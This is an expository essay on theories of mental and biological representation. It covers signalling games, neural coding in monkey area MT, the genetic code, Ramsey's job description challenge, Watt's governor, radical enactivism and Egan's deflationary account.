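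Without signals, a female would do best to refuse every male, for a payoff of 1. When a high-quality male signals, she accepts him half the time and gets 1.5 on average, compared with only 0.5 when a low-quality male signals. The functional content is therefore "high quality", and half of the signals are false. Shea and colleagues call it deception when a female accepts a low-quality male who has signalled, because he gains and she loses from her response to a false signal. If she refuses him, they call it only attempted deception.

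Shea and colleagues distinguish deception from deliberate vagueness. In one of Skyrms's games, the sender uses the same signal in two states, and the receiver responds with an act that has a payoff of 10 for the sender and 8 for the receiver. If the receiver knew which state obtained, he could choose an act that gave him 10 and the sender only 2. Skyrms calls this deception because the signal always raises the probability of a state that doesn't obtain. Shea and colleagues say the sender is only withholding information. The signal's content is that one of the two states obtains, which is true, and the receiver still does better than he would without signals. This description seems better, because otherwise every imprecise signal would count as misinformation.

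Signals can lack functional content even when they match the states perfectly. This happens in some games with costly signals, because both players end up worse off than if nobody signalled. Players who are still learning a code also send signals without functional content. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests basing content instead on the information that a signal would carry in the nearest stable code that distinguishes the states.

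### Reports and commands

One lantern could mean "The British are coming by land" or "Guard the road". If both players follow the code, the number of lanterns always corresponds to both the route and the act, so it carries as much information about the act as about the route. Lewis noticed this. *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes the signals in his games as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives.

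Millikan thinks that many animal signals are both messages and commands. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that has a head at each end. A bee's dance indicates where the nectar is and directs other bees to fly there.

Both contents belong to the same signal, but either can go wrong without the other. Suppose the players have settled on Revere's code and the sender shows one lantern.

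| British come by | Receiver guards | As a report | As a command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| land | road | true | obeyed | success |
| land | shore | true | disobeyed | failure |
| sea | road | false | obeyed | failure |
| sea | shore | false | disobeyed | success |

In the last case, two mistakes cancel out. So we can't define a false signal as one that leads to failure on a given occasion. We have to compare each player's action with the rule that has made the code successful in general.

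Some signals are more like reports and others more like commands. Lewis suggested that a signal is a command if the sender has to work out what to do, and a report if the receiver does. Simon Huttegger (2007) explored this idea with evolutionary models in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*. Kevin Zollman (2011) looked instead at how much information a signal carries about states and how much about acts.

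Suppose the British have four equally likely routes, two that require guarding the road and two that require guarding the shore. With a separate signal for each route, the receiver gets two bits of information about the route and has to match it to an act. With only two signals, one for each act, he gets one bit, which is enough to determine what he should do but leaves two routes open. Under both Lewis's suggestion and Zollman's, the four signals would count as reports and the two signals as commands.

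But one could still read "Guard the road" as a report that the British are coming by one of two routes. A change in circumstances can help decide whether it is a report or a command. If a bridge collapses, so that one of the road routes now ends at the shore, only the receiver has to change his rule when there are four signals, by responding differently to one of them, whereas only the sender has to change his when there are two. We can check who has to change even if neither player understands the signals, because "judgement" here may be no more than a fixed table that matches routes to acts.

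This way of drawing the distinction also applies inside an animal. If hunger determines whether the frog snaps when its optic fibres fire, the firing is more like a report, which other mechanisms combine with the state of its stomach. If the firing always produced the same snap, it would be as much a command as a report. Human languages usually mark the difference, for example by the form of the verb. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) uses a simple signalling game to show that players can learn to mark it too.

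### Who chooses the states and payoffs?

The urns contain no hidden interpreter, but the model does assume that the sender can tell land from sea and that both players can detect success before they add a ball. These assumptions are modest. A simple sensor can respond differently to two states, and a mechanism can strengthen whatever was active when food arrived without having any concept of food. In the version with natural selection, nothing has to detect success, because unsuccessful players leave fewer offspring.

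If the model is about real animals, the payoffs aren't arbitrary either, because a biologist can be wrong about what helps a frog reproduce.

The choice of states is harder to justify. Suppose that snapping at a fly feeds the frog while snapping at a drifting seed wastes energy. If the modeller lists "fly", "seed" and "nothing there" as the states, the functional content of the optic fibre's firing is "fly", which is false when a seed drifts past. If she lists only "small dark moving thing" and "nothing there", the content is "small dark moving thing", and the same firing is true. The frog is the same in both cases, but the formula can only assign content from the states she lists, so she has supplied part of the content herself.

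Shea and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They have no general rule for when to treat two states as one, and they don't want a rule that would turn every vague code into a perfect one. They also report that William Harms worried about whether we can divide the world into states objectively, so he replaced states of the world with states of the sender's senses and their associated payoffs. That makes the list of states less arbitrary, but it identifies only what the fibre responds to, not what in the world its signal is about.

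One could instead count two states as different only if some act has a different payoff in each. The frog's signal would then mean something like "food", as it does for Millikan. But a large fly provides more food than a small one, and a slightly more distant fly takes more energy to catch. The rule would therefore separate far more states than the frog's eye can distinguish, and somebody would have to decide which differences were small enough to ignore.

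## Neural codes and genetic messages

A neuroscientist also chooses a list of states when she decides which stimuli to show an animal. If she shows a monkey only dots that drift left or right, she may describe a cell's firing as a code for left and right, whatever the monkey's brain does with that firing. Geneticists who call DNA a code seem to have a better candidate for a reader, because cells contain machinery that uses it to build proteins.

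### Working out the stimulus from the firing

Most cells in the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex have a preferred direction. They fire most when something moves in that direction across their patch of the visual field. Researchers can therefore build a decoder, a rule for inferring the stimulus from the firing.

In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) describe a simple decoder. They recorded from a cell while dots moved either in its preferred direction or in the opposite one. They imagined an "antineuron" that behaves the same way but prefers the opposite direction. The decoder picks the preferred direction of whichever cell fires more. In an invented example, each cell fires 20, 30 or 40 times when the dots move in its preferred direction and 10, 20 or 30 times when they move the opposite way, with each count equally likely.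 Of the nine possible pairs of counts, the cell that prefers the actual direction fires more in six, the same in two and less in one. If the decoder tosses a coin to break ties, it is right seven times out of nine, or 78 per cent of the time.

In the real experiment, only some of the dots moved together, while the rest jumped at random. For one typical cell, the decoder was right 82 per cent of the time when 4.4 per cent of the dots moved together. The monkey, watching the same displays, needed 6.1 per cent to do equally well, but the two sets of results did not differ significantly. For 76 per cent of the 60 cells, the decoder's threshold (the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to be right 82 per cent of the time) was between half and twice the monkey's.

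A single cell in MT therefore carries about as much information as the monkey needs for its judgement. But the researchers did the decoding, and they knew that there were only two possible directions and had a record of how the cell had responded to each. Their method would have worked just as well if nothing else in the brain had responded to the cell. DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998) similarly point out in *Cortical area MT and the perception of stereoscopic depth* that cells that respond selectively to depth don't necessarily help the animal to see it.

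Most decoders combine many cells. A linear decoder multiplies each cell's firing rate by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Neuroscientists often use one because the next group of cells could plausibly do something similar, but a linear decoder can miss information that the cells carry. Suppose that exactly one of two cells fires when an animal sees a cat, and that both or neither fire when it sees a dog. Anyone who knows this rule can tell cats from dogs perfectly, but no choice of weights and threshold will separate them.

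The retina's activity also carries information about whether the animal is looking at a cat, but only a complicated decoder could extract it. Baker and colleagues compare this activity to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for people with the key and the means to use it. The rest of the animal's visual system can decode this activity, so a scientist's failure to find the cat with a linear decoder wouldn't show that the brain can't find it.

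### Is "code" the wrong word for what neurons do?

The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argues that neural codes are a poor basis for theories of the brain. He first points out that these codes depend on details of the experiment that the firing itself doesn't carry. Suppose a cell fires 40 times a second for a bright bar moving right, 20 times for a bright bar moving up, and 20 times for a dim bar moving right. As long as the experimenter shows only bright bars, 20 means "up". Outside the laboratory, brightness varies, so 20 could mean either a bright bar moving up or a dim bar moving right.

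Brette also argues that a code carries information only if one already knows the meaning of the things it refers to. An experimenter can compare the firing with the bar, but the animal has only its own sensory signals and actions, and must build its knowledge from the relations between them. Lastly, he thinks the metaphor misrepresents the brain's causal structure. A code suggests a message passing along a line, whereas neurons affect one another in loops, and each spike is an event with effects at a particular time.

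The journal published 27 commentaries, and Brette answered them in *Neural coding* (2019). Lehky and Sereno suggested looking at the responses of many cells together. That seems a good answer to the problem of the dim bar, because other cells could supply the brightness. It helps less with the problem of reference, because a longer list of firing rates doesn't include what the rates are about. Brette adds that scientists are still the ones who notice relations between such lists.

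De Wit and colleagues proposed that neuroscientists should ask what the brain could decode, rather than what an experimenter can. Brette replies that decoding means turning a message back into its original form, as a telegraph clerk turns Morse code back into words, and the brain doesn't turn spikes back into moving bars. He is right about the word "decode", but a consumer in Millikan's sense doesn't have to restore the original, so a signal can have content even if nothing decodes it.

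Gallistel defends codes with the example of animals that steer by the sun. Suppose food lies at a compass bearing of 120 degrees and the sun is at 90. The animal must head 30 degrees to the right of the sun, but only 15 degrees to the right once the sun has moved to 105. Gallistel concludes that the animal's brain must subtract one angle from the other, and so must encode both. Brette objects to "must" because it assumes that the animal solves the problem as a scientist would. Something in the animal has to compensate for the sun's movement, but it might do so without a separate state for each angle. To show that Gallistel was right, researchers would have to find such states and interfere with them.

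Schultz and Gava defined a neural code as the rules by which events in the world map on to neural activity. Some heart cells fire faster when a person runs faster, but Schultz and Gava deny that these cells encode running speed. Brette objects that their definition doesn't explain why the cells don't encode it. Teleosemantics can explain this, because the firing makes the heart beat and no mechanism uses it as a measure of running speed.

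Brette's most general objection, which is close to Dennett's, is that encodings need a reader, and someone then has to explain the reading. Mirski and Bickhard agree, because they think only an interpreter who already knows both the code and what it stands for can use it. This is a good objection to the view that a code by itself explains how an animal understands its surroundings. It doesn't refute Millikan or Shea, who hold that a consumer of a signal, such as a bee in the hive, needn't know what the signal means.

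Some defended talk of codes without claiming that codes are literally there. Garson thinks the metaphor was necessary for Edgar Adrian's early twentieth-century research, which showed that sensory nerves fire faster when a stimulus is stronger. Brette answers that meteorologists study how air pressure relates to rain without supposing that one encodes the other. But he accepts that it can be reasonable to talk of communication in the sense organs and even in the optic nerve, a narrow channel through which activity mostly flows one way. The frog's fibres are therefore among the easier cases for the metaphor.

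### Information, usable information and used information

Baker and colleagues sort the ways scientists and philosophers use the word "representation" into three levels, without trying to choose one correct meaning. The levels suit different kinds of research.

| Level | What a state has to do | Typical evidence | Can it misrepresent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | depend statistically on something | a correlation | no |
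| Usable | carry relevant information, or carry it in a form that a mechanism could use | a decoder that works | yes, given a task or decoder that the researcher assumes |
| Used | affect later processes or behaviour | stimulation or damage that changes what the animal does | yes, if it causes an action that would suit different facts |

They illustrate the difference with an area of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. Suppose it responds in exactly the same way to an electric socket that looks like a face. This is the disjunction problem again, with "a face or a face-like socket" in place of "a fly or a seed". A researcher who assumes that the area's task is to recognise people will count its response to the socket as an error, while one who assumes that the task is to find face-like shapes will count it as correct. Nothing at this level shows which assumption is right.

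Brette and his critics also disagreed about whether a brain can build information. Schultz and Gava thought it cannot, because processing cannot increase the information a signal carries about its source. Baker and colleagues point out that processing can still make more of that information usable. The later stages of vision carry no more information about cats than the retina does, but they carry it in a form that a linear decoder can extract.

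To show that the brain uses the information, researchers usually have to interfere with it. Electrical stimulation of the face area can make people see face-like things, and damage to it can impair their recognition of faces while sparing other visual abilities. When someone makes a mistake, researchers can look for the state that caused the wrong action, but the fault may lie in how that state was used. When a person has just put on prism glasses, for example, their visual states may carry all the information needed to reach for a cup, but the mechanism that moves the arm still uses them according to the old rule. Baker and colleagues call this "misuse".

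### Stimulating the cells

Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome directly tested use in 1990. Their monkeys looked at a fixed point while dots moved elsewhere on the screen, in either the preferred direction of a group of MT cells or the opposite one. The dots then disappeared and two lights came on, one for each direction. Each monkey reported its judgement by looking at one of the lights, and got a drink if it was right.

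Neighbouring cells in MT tend to prefer the same direction, so a weak current can excite a group of cells with similar preferences. On half of the trials, in random order, the researchers applied 10-microampere pulses, 200 a second, for as long as the dots were on the screen. If the brain uses the cells' firing as a sign of motion, the monkey should choose the cells' preferred direction more often on the trials with current.

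Newsome and colleagues report that the current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites: 18 of 38 in one monkey, 9 of 16 in another and 3 of 8 in the third. At 29 of these 30 sites, the monkey chose the cells' preferred direction more often. Chance alone would have produced about three significant sites, and those would not have favoured the preferred direction so consistently. In one experiment the current had the same effect as making an extra 7.7 per cent of the dots move in the preferred direction, and in a second experiment the figure was 20.1 per cent.

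The researchers also considered whether the current was simply pushing the eyes towards one of the lights. They thought this unlikely, partly because the required eye movements varied widely from site to site. When they showed the dots in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells don't respond to, the effect shrank greatly or vanished. So the monkeys seem to have used the firing as a sign of motion in a particular place, and not as a general preference for moving one way.

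Damage to MT also impaired motion perception. After a small injection of a nerve poison, a monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to tell their direction, but it could judge stationary stripes as well as before. It recovered within a week. A monkey that lost all of MT on one side never fully recovered, but it did improve after the first week, so other parts of the brain must be able to do some of the same work.

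In a later experiment, Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen also timed the monkeys' choices (*Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, 2003). Stimulation made them quicker to choose the preferred direction and slower to choose the other. This suggests that the firing counts as evidence for one direction and against its opposite, even when it doesn't change the final choice.

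These experiments are much better evidence that the brain uses a signal than a successful decoder is, but they leave the signal's exact content open. When the dots drift left and the current makes the monkey choose right, the extra firing has caused an error. But the monkeys could report only two directions in each session, so their choices can't show whether the firing meant "moving right", "moving right at this speed" or "more motion to the right than to the left". Many MT cells also respond selectively to depth, and DeAngelis and colleagues found that stimulating MT could bias judgements of depth. An experimenter who had tested only depth might have called MT a depth area. The content we can infer from a stimulation experiment depends partly on what the experimenter trained the animal to report.

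### Can a single neuron be a receiver?

The monkey gets the drink, but its MT cells send their signals to other neurons. In "A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain" (2012), the philosopher Rosa Cao, one of Baker's co-authors, asks whether a neuron can be the receiver of a meaningful signal. She requires that a receiver be able to gain something from its environment by acting on the signals, and that it have some flexibility in how it responds.

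A single neuron does badly on both counts. Whether it fires depends on its inputs and its own physical properties, so it has little choice of response. Its environment consists of fluid and other cells, and it cannot act on dots on a screen. Cao concludes that signals between single neurons are at best weakly meaningful, although their activity can carry plenty of statistical information. In her view, genuine representation of the outside world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism, to which any group of neurons makes only a small contribution.

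Cao's view resembles Bennett and Hacker's, but her argument is based on rewards and responses, not on the proper use of words. Her requirement of flexibility may be easier to meet than it seems, since learning changes how a neuron responds to the same inputs. She also requires that the receiver itself gain something, which is more than Millikan's theory demands. A frog's tectum doesn't eat flies, but selection preserved it because it helped feed frogs. If that is enough, even a single neuron could be part of a consumer whose success we measure by what happens to the frog. But Cao is right that we can't find this success by looking at the neuron. The MT cell's firing is about motion, if it's about anything, because of what the whole monkey can do with it.

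### From messenger RNA to protein

Merker, another of Brette's commentators, thinks neuroscientists misuse the word "code". In his view, a real code has arbitrary rules, meaning other rules would also have worked. His example is the genetic code, which matches groups of three chemical units to amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into messenger RNA, a chain of four kinds of unit, abbreviated A, C, G and U. A ribosome, a large cluster of RNA and proteins, attaches to the chain and moves along it three units at a time. Smaller molecules called transfer RNAs each carry an amino acid at one end and, at the other, a triplet that pairs with one or more triplets on the chain. When the ribosome reaches UGU, a transfer RNA carrying the amino acid cysteine pairs with that triplet, and the ribosome adds the cysteine to the growing protein. Of the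 64 possible triplets, 61 normally lead to one of twenty amino acids, and the other three end the protein.

The ribosome checks how well the triplets fit, but not which amino acid is attached. In 1962 François Chapeville, Fritz Lipmann and colleagues attached cysteine to its usual transfer RNA, then chemically removed the sulphur, which turned the cysteine into alanine. Ribosomes added the alanine where they would normally have added cysteine. The rules of the code therefore depend less on the ribosome than on the enzymes that attach amino acids to transfer RNAs. Each enzyme typically handles only one amino acid, so no single molecule contains the whole code.

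The ribosome reads messenger RNA only in the sense that a player piano reads its roll. It responds to each triplet in a regular and useful way, and chemists can explain how without assuming that anything understands the message. It would also fail Cao's test, because it has hardly any flexibility and does not benefit from the proteins it makes.

Chapeville's experiment also leaves open what UGU means. If it means "add cysteine", the ribosomes failed to carry out the instruction, but if it means "add whatever is on the matching transfer RNA", they carried it out correctly. Even complete knowledge of the chemistry doesn't settle which reading is right. Millikan's method favours "add cysteine", because cells survived by getting the right proteins, while a theory based on what the ribosome can detect favours the second reading. The same choice arose with the frog's signal, which could mean food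 or a small dark moving thing.

The code also varies a little. In the main part of a human cell, the triplet UGA ends a protein, but in mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have their own ribosomes, it adds the amino acid tryptophan. The triplet is the same in both places, so its content must depend on the surrounding machinery, though nobody has to interpret it.

### How far does the message reach?

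Newspaper reports of genes for height, baldness and risk-taking suggest that DNA contains messages about much more than proteins. The biologist John Maynard Smith defended a broad use of such language in "The Concept of Information in Biology" (2000). A dark cloud carries information about rain, but predicting rain is not why it is dark. A gene, by contrast, has its sequence because that sequence had useful effects in earlier generations. Maynard Smith concluded that natural selection gives genes intentional content, much as an engineer gives a program its purpose.

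The philosopher Paul Griffiths replied in "Genetic Information: A Metaphor in Search of a Theory" (2001). He accepts the code that relates DNA to amino acids, but thinks that most other talk of genetic information does not distinguish genes from other causes. If information is just a statistical dependence, the environment carries it too. Red-eared slider turtles have no sex chromosomes, and their eggs produce males at about 26°C and females at about 31°C. If half the eggs in a nursery are kept at each temperature, the temperature carries one bit of information about a hatchling's sex, while the hatchling's genes carry almost none.

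Maynard Smith could answer that the sand's temperature isn't a message, because producing females isn't why the sand is warm. Griffiths points out that selection has shaped things besides genes that parents pass on. Aphids, for example, pass on bacteria that make nutrients their offspring need. If a history of selection is enough for a message, these bacteria may carry one too. This argument shows that genes aren't unique, but not that they lack content, unless one assumes that only genes could have it.

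Peter Godfrey-Smith took a narrower view in "On the Theoretical Role of 'Genetic Coding'" (2000). He argued that genes code for the order of amino acids in proteins and for nothing further along the causal chain. The idea of a code helped biologists explain how cells put amino acids in order. Once they are in order, the protein folds and interacts with other molecules by ordinary chemistry, without a further code.

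Sickle-cell disease illustrates the difference between what a gene codes for and its other effects. A change of one unit turns the triplet GAG into GUG, so the ribosome adds valine to haemoglobin instead of glutamic acid. People with two copies of the changed gene have misshapen red blood cells and often severe anaemia, while people with one copy have some protection against malaria. On Godfrey-Smith's view, the gene codes for valine at that position, but not for the anaemia or the protection, which are effects of the gene.

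His restriction fits the ribosome well, but it excludes DNA that controls when and where cells use a gene. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory took a mouse gene involved in eye development and activated it in parts of fruit flies that don't normally form eyes. Fly eyes grew on the wings and legs. One could say that the gene means "make an eye here", but one could equally call it a switch, because the fly already had the mechanisms for making an eye and the mouse gene only set them off.

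Nicholas Shea argues in "Inherited Representations Are Read in Development" (2013) that development really does read inherited representations. He thinks selection in earlier generations can make genes carry information about an animal's likely surroundings, and that the developing animal can combine this information with signs from its own life.

Suppose a small mammal is equally likely to be born in a cold valley or a mild one. Selection has made one gene variant common in the cold valley, where 80 per cent of newborns have it, compared with 20 per cent in the mild valley. Early frost is also a sign of cold, because it occurs in 70 per cent of years in the cold valley and 30 per cent in the mild one. If an animal has the variant and there is no early frost, the chance that it is in the cold valley is

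$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx0.63$$

With both the variant and a frost, the chance is about 90 per cent. An animal that could grow fur of different thicknesses would do best to use both signs. On Shea's account, the variant can then misrepresent. If an animal with the variant is born in the mild valley, its development has used a false sign of cold, even though its ribosomes made no errors.

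This goes beyond Godfrey-Smith's code, since the content concerns the weather and not an amino acid. It also gives developmental mechanisms a role as consumers, because their response to the gene depends on what else they detect. If animals began to move between the valleys, so that 60 per cent of newborns in the cold valley had the variant and 40 per cent in the mild one, the chance of cold given the variant and no frost would fall to about 39 per cent. Selection should then favour animals that rely more on the frost and less on the gene. Shea argues that development draws on both sources in biologists' models and in real cases, and that selection has apparently adjusted how much it relies on each. A sceptic could predict the same change by counting how many young survive under each rule for growing fur, without calling the gene variant a representation.

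## Whether content explains anything

A sceptic about genetic messages can accept everything biologists have learned about genes and still ask what the word "representation" adds. The philosopher William Ramsey puts this question to psychologists and neuroscientists in *Demands on a representational theory* (2007), the first chapter of *Representation Reconsidered*. He asks them to say what a state does as a representation that it doesn't do merely as a cause, and calls this the job description challenge.

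Ramsey thinks many scientists mistakenly call a state a representation when the state they describe only passes on an effect. A biologist would make a similar mistake if she said that an organ contains a pump but, when asked how it pumps, said only that it soaks up a chemical, as a sponge does.

He distinguishes this challenge from the problem of content. A compass needle indicates north because the earth's magnetic field turns it, but it works as a representation because a hiker consults it. Someone could understand the magnetism fully without knowing what a compass is for. Similarly, a theory might explain how a brain state gets its content without explaining what difference that content makes.

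The brain contains no interpreter like the hiker, so the job description can't mention one. It also can't be so undemanding that almost everything meets it. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed that one thing designates another, for a given process, if the process takes the first as input and its behaviour then depends on the second. Ramsey objects that, by this definition, a beer he drinks would designate his lunch, because the way he digests the beer depends on what else he has eaten.

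### Firing pins and maps

Ramsey calls a state a receptor if scientists say it represents something because it reliably responds to that thing. The frog's optic fibres are an example. He argues that receptors fail the challenge even if we add Dretske's requirement that the state have the function of responding in this way.

Ramsey's best-known example is the firing pin of a gun, which Sprevak (2011) explains in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*. The pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and designers put it in the gun for that reason, so it meets Dretske's conditions. But a gunsmith can explain everything the pin does without saying that it represents the trigger. Ramsey thinks the same is true of the cells in the visual cortex called edge detectors, because their dependence on edges fully explains what they do without any appeal to their supposed content.

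A correlation can be used without being used as information. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) recounts Ramsey's example of a gardener who plants a tree where it will give shade at a certain time of day. She relies on the way the shadow depends on the sun's position, but she wants to stay cool, not to find out where the sun is. If she also used the shadow as a sundial, it would be a representation.

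Ramsey thinks maps and models can pass the test. He describes a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the front wheels, so the car stays on an S-shaped road that it can't detect. The groove takes the place of the road, and the car succeeds only because the two have the same shape. Ramsey finds inner models like this mainly in older theories that compare the mind to a program working on symbols. He thinks neuroscientists and people who model the brain with artificial neural networks mostly describe receptors.

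But the groove also has the same shape as many rivers, so its shape alone doesn't make it about the road. Ramsey answers that what it is about depends on what we are trying to explain. If we want to explain how a rat gets home, its inner map represents its surroundings and not some arrangement of stars that happens to match. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content before there were human scientists. Ramsey also hints that a map is about the surroundings that shaped it and that the rat uses it to navigate. This answer needs no observer, but it relies on causal dependence and use, which Ramsey had found insufficient in the case of receptors.

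Morgan has two further replies in defense of receptors as representations. The first is that Ramsey has shown only that reliable responding isn't *enough* to make something a representation. Fruit flies use temperature-sensitive neurons to avoid heat, as the gardener uses her tree, but these neurons may also inform the fly where the heat is. People use weather forecasts to decide whether to take an umbrella, and the forecasts are still informative.

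The second reply is that receptors and maps aren't really different. Suppose one of the fly's neurons fires 10 times a second at 20°C, 20 times at 25°C and 30 times at 30°C. The differences between these firing rates match the differences between the temperatures, just as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Even a detector that is only on or off is a very simple map. Morgan accepts that this makes maps less special. He finds structures of the same sort in plants, and concludes that we need a richer idea of representation to explain memory and imagination.

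Sprevak's reply is that we shouldn't consider a detector in isolation. The activity of edge detectors contributes to a person's model of the scene in front of her, and that model helps to explain why she puts her cup on the table and not just beside it. This seems a good reply for the monkeys' motion-sensitive cells, whose firing counted as evidence for one direction and against the other. A firing pin has only one effect, and nothing weighs its movement against other evidence. (*Representation Re-construed* agrees with Ramsey that rust doesn't represent water and oxygen, but doubts that he has fairly described what cognitive scientists mean by a receptor.)

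Command-like states also have to meet a job description to count as representations. Ward (2026) proposes that they meet it only if we can separate them from any particular behaviour. A state that always makes an animal lick would fail. A state that makes the animal walk to the river, dig or lick wet leaves, depending on where it is, might count as a command to get water. The firing pin fails again, because it can only do one thing to a cartridge.

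### Watt's governor

In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder used a steam engine to argue that a system can control something well without representations. The engine turns a flywheel, which has to keep a steady speed although the steam pressure and the workload vary. A device could do this by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction, adjusting the steam valve and starting again. James Watt's governor keeps the speed steady without any of these separate steps.

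The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. Less steam gets through, so the engine slows down and the arms drop again. If $\theta$ is the angle between each arm and the spindle, the arms obey the equation

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}=\Omega^2\sin\theta\cos\theta-\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta-r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

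where $\Omega$ is the speed of the spindle, $l$ the length of the arms, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $r$ a measure of friction. At a steady speed the arms stop moving up or down, and the equation reduces to $\cos\theta=g/(l\,\Omega^2)$. Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and at about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times a minute.

Van Gelder denies that the angle of the arms represents the speed. The angle matches the speed only when the engine is running steadily. If the workload suddenly drops and the spindle speeds up from 50 turns a minute to 60, the arms need time to rise from 44 degrees. Meanwhile, the angle and the speed continuously change each other, and he thinks this relationship is too subtle for the idea of representation to capture.

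The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the arm angle does represent the flywheel's speed. The valve has to respond to the speed, but it is connected only to the arms, so their angle stands in for the speed. One can also turn the delay into an argument for Bechtel. If an angle of 44 degrees stands for 50 turns a minute, then it is wrong while the spindle is already turning 60 times a minute, and the possibility of error is supposed to be a sign of content. (Bechtel's paper troubled at least one admirer of van Gelder, who wrote about it in *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015).)

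We can call the delay an error, but we don't need to, because the equation predicts how long it lasts without any reference to content. The equation doesn't apply to an electronic governor, but "it lets in less steam when the engine runs too fast" describes both that device and Watt's. So we can see what the two have in common without appealing to content, though Bechtel might say that content helps. The governor is therefore good evidence that a control system can work without anything that we *have* to call a message.

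The governor is weaker evidence about minds, because it responds only to an engine that is turning it at the time. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had already argued in 1994 that success with simple tasks of this kind may not extend to reasoning about absent things. Someone planning tomorrow's walk at her kitchen table gets no feedback from the streets, so something in her has to take their place.

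### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further than Ramsey. In *Radicalizing enactivism* (2013), they argue that basic minds, meaning those that don't depend on language and culture, have no content at all. Bennett and Hacker object when scientists say that a part of a frog represents a fly, but Hutto and Myin object even when they say it of the whole frog. In outline, their argument is:

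1. A state has content only if it can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate.
2. Covariation, the dependence of one state on another, doesn't make either state true or false.
3. Natural selection can explain why an animal responds to some things and not to others, but it doesn't turn the response into a claim about those things.
4. Nothing else in the nature or history of a creature without language could supply content.
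5. So basic minds have no content.

Hutto and Myin call the difficulty of finding a natural source for truth and accuracy the hard problem of content. *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2016), a review of their book, quotes their claim that "informational content is incompatible with explanatory naturalism", the policy of explaining things only in ways that fit the natural sciences. According to Rupert (2018), they share part of their complaint with Ramsey, which is that the states in these theories don't do their work *as* representations.

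The second premise is hard to dispute, since smoke covaries with fire but can't be mistaken about it. Teleosemanticists reject the third. They agree that the frog's snap, which Hutto and Myin call a targeted response, is aimed at flies or food because of what fed its ancestors. But they think this history also provides a standard by which the signal that triggers the snap can be false.

Hutto and Myin can answer that failing isn't the same as being false. A damaged heart fails to do what selection favoured it for doing, but nobody calls it inaccurate. This answer works less well for the honeybee, whose dance can be wrong in a way that a heart can't. If two seconds of waggling sends other bees 400 metres and three seconds sends them 600, a bee that waggles for two seconds about nectar 600 metres away is wrong by 200 metres. Because each length of dance goes with a different distance, even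 a dance no bee has performed before can be accurate or inaccurate.

It is unclear what more skeptics want from truth and falsity if they still insist that bees only respond to dances in a systematic way, and that a "wrong" dance is just one that leads to a wasted flight. If they think a state can be false only for a creature that understands what a mistake is, they bring back the interpreter that teleosemanticists were trying to do without. If they require less than that, the bees may already meet the requirement.

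Hutto and Myin accept that people who have learned a language have thoughts with content. So they need to explain how the first speakers, whose minds had no content, began to say things that were true or false, and they appeal to shared social practices. The signalling games show how creatures without thoughts could come to share a code, but the third premise implies that such a code is only a set of matching responses. Hutto and Myin therefore need to identify a feature of human practices that turns responses into claims, and a teleosemanticist will ask why the bees' practices lack it.

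The two don't want scientists to stop studying the brain's internal states. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a critical post on the book, says they would reinterpret these states as signs without meaning, and compares this with a proposal Stephen Stich made in 1983. The post adds that Stich had a better excuse, because he wrote before teleosemantics was available.

### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan accepts that scientists can say a state represents an edge or a fly, but she doesn't think this content explains behaviour. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she is a realist about vehicles, the states that carry content, and a pragmatist about content itself. The vehicles are really in the brain, but we attribute content to them because it is useful. The same state could have had a different content, or none. *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her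 2025 book, illustrates this with David Marr's theory of how the visual system finds edges.

In Marr's theory, an early visual mechanism takes in the brightness of the image at each point, smooths out small irregularities and calculates how the brightness changes across the image. A simplified version uses one row of seven points that has already been smoothed. For each point, we add the brightness of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own.

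| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Result | – | 2 | 6 | 0 | −6 | −2 | – |

The results change from positive to negative at point 4, in the middle of the steepest rise in brightness. A mechanism that detects such changes of sign will therefore find where brightness changes most sharply.

Egan calls the numbers described so far the mathematical content. Her theory of the mechanism also includes facts about the animal's normal surroundings, for example that brightness tends to change sharply where one object ends and another begins. She thinks these facts, together with the calculation and the way neurons carry it out, fully explain how the animal finds edges. She calls the claim that the change of sign *represents an edge* a gloss, meaning an informal description added to the theory.

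The gloss lets us sort what the mechanism does into successes and mistakes. Suppose a sharp shadow falls across a flat pavement, and a walker lifts her foot to step over it. The mechanism has calculated correctly, so we can call its output a mistake only if we describe it as "the edge of an object" rather than "a boundary between light and dark". Egan, in *Reply to Matthen*, adds that a theory has to answer the ordinary questions people started with, such as how we see the edge of a table. An answer about changes of sign would leave them puzzled.

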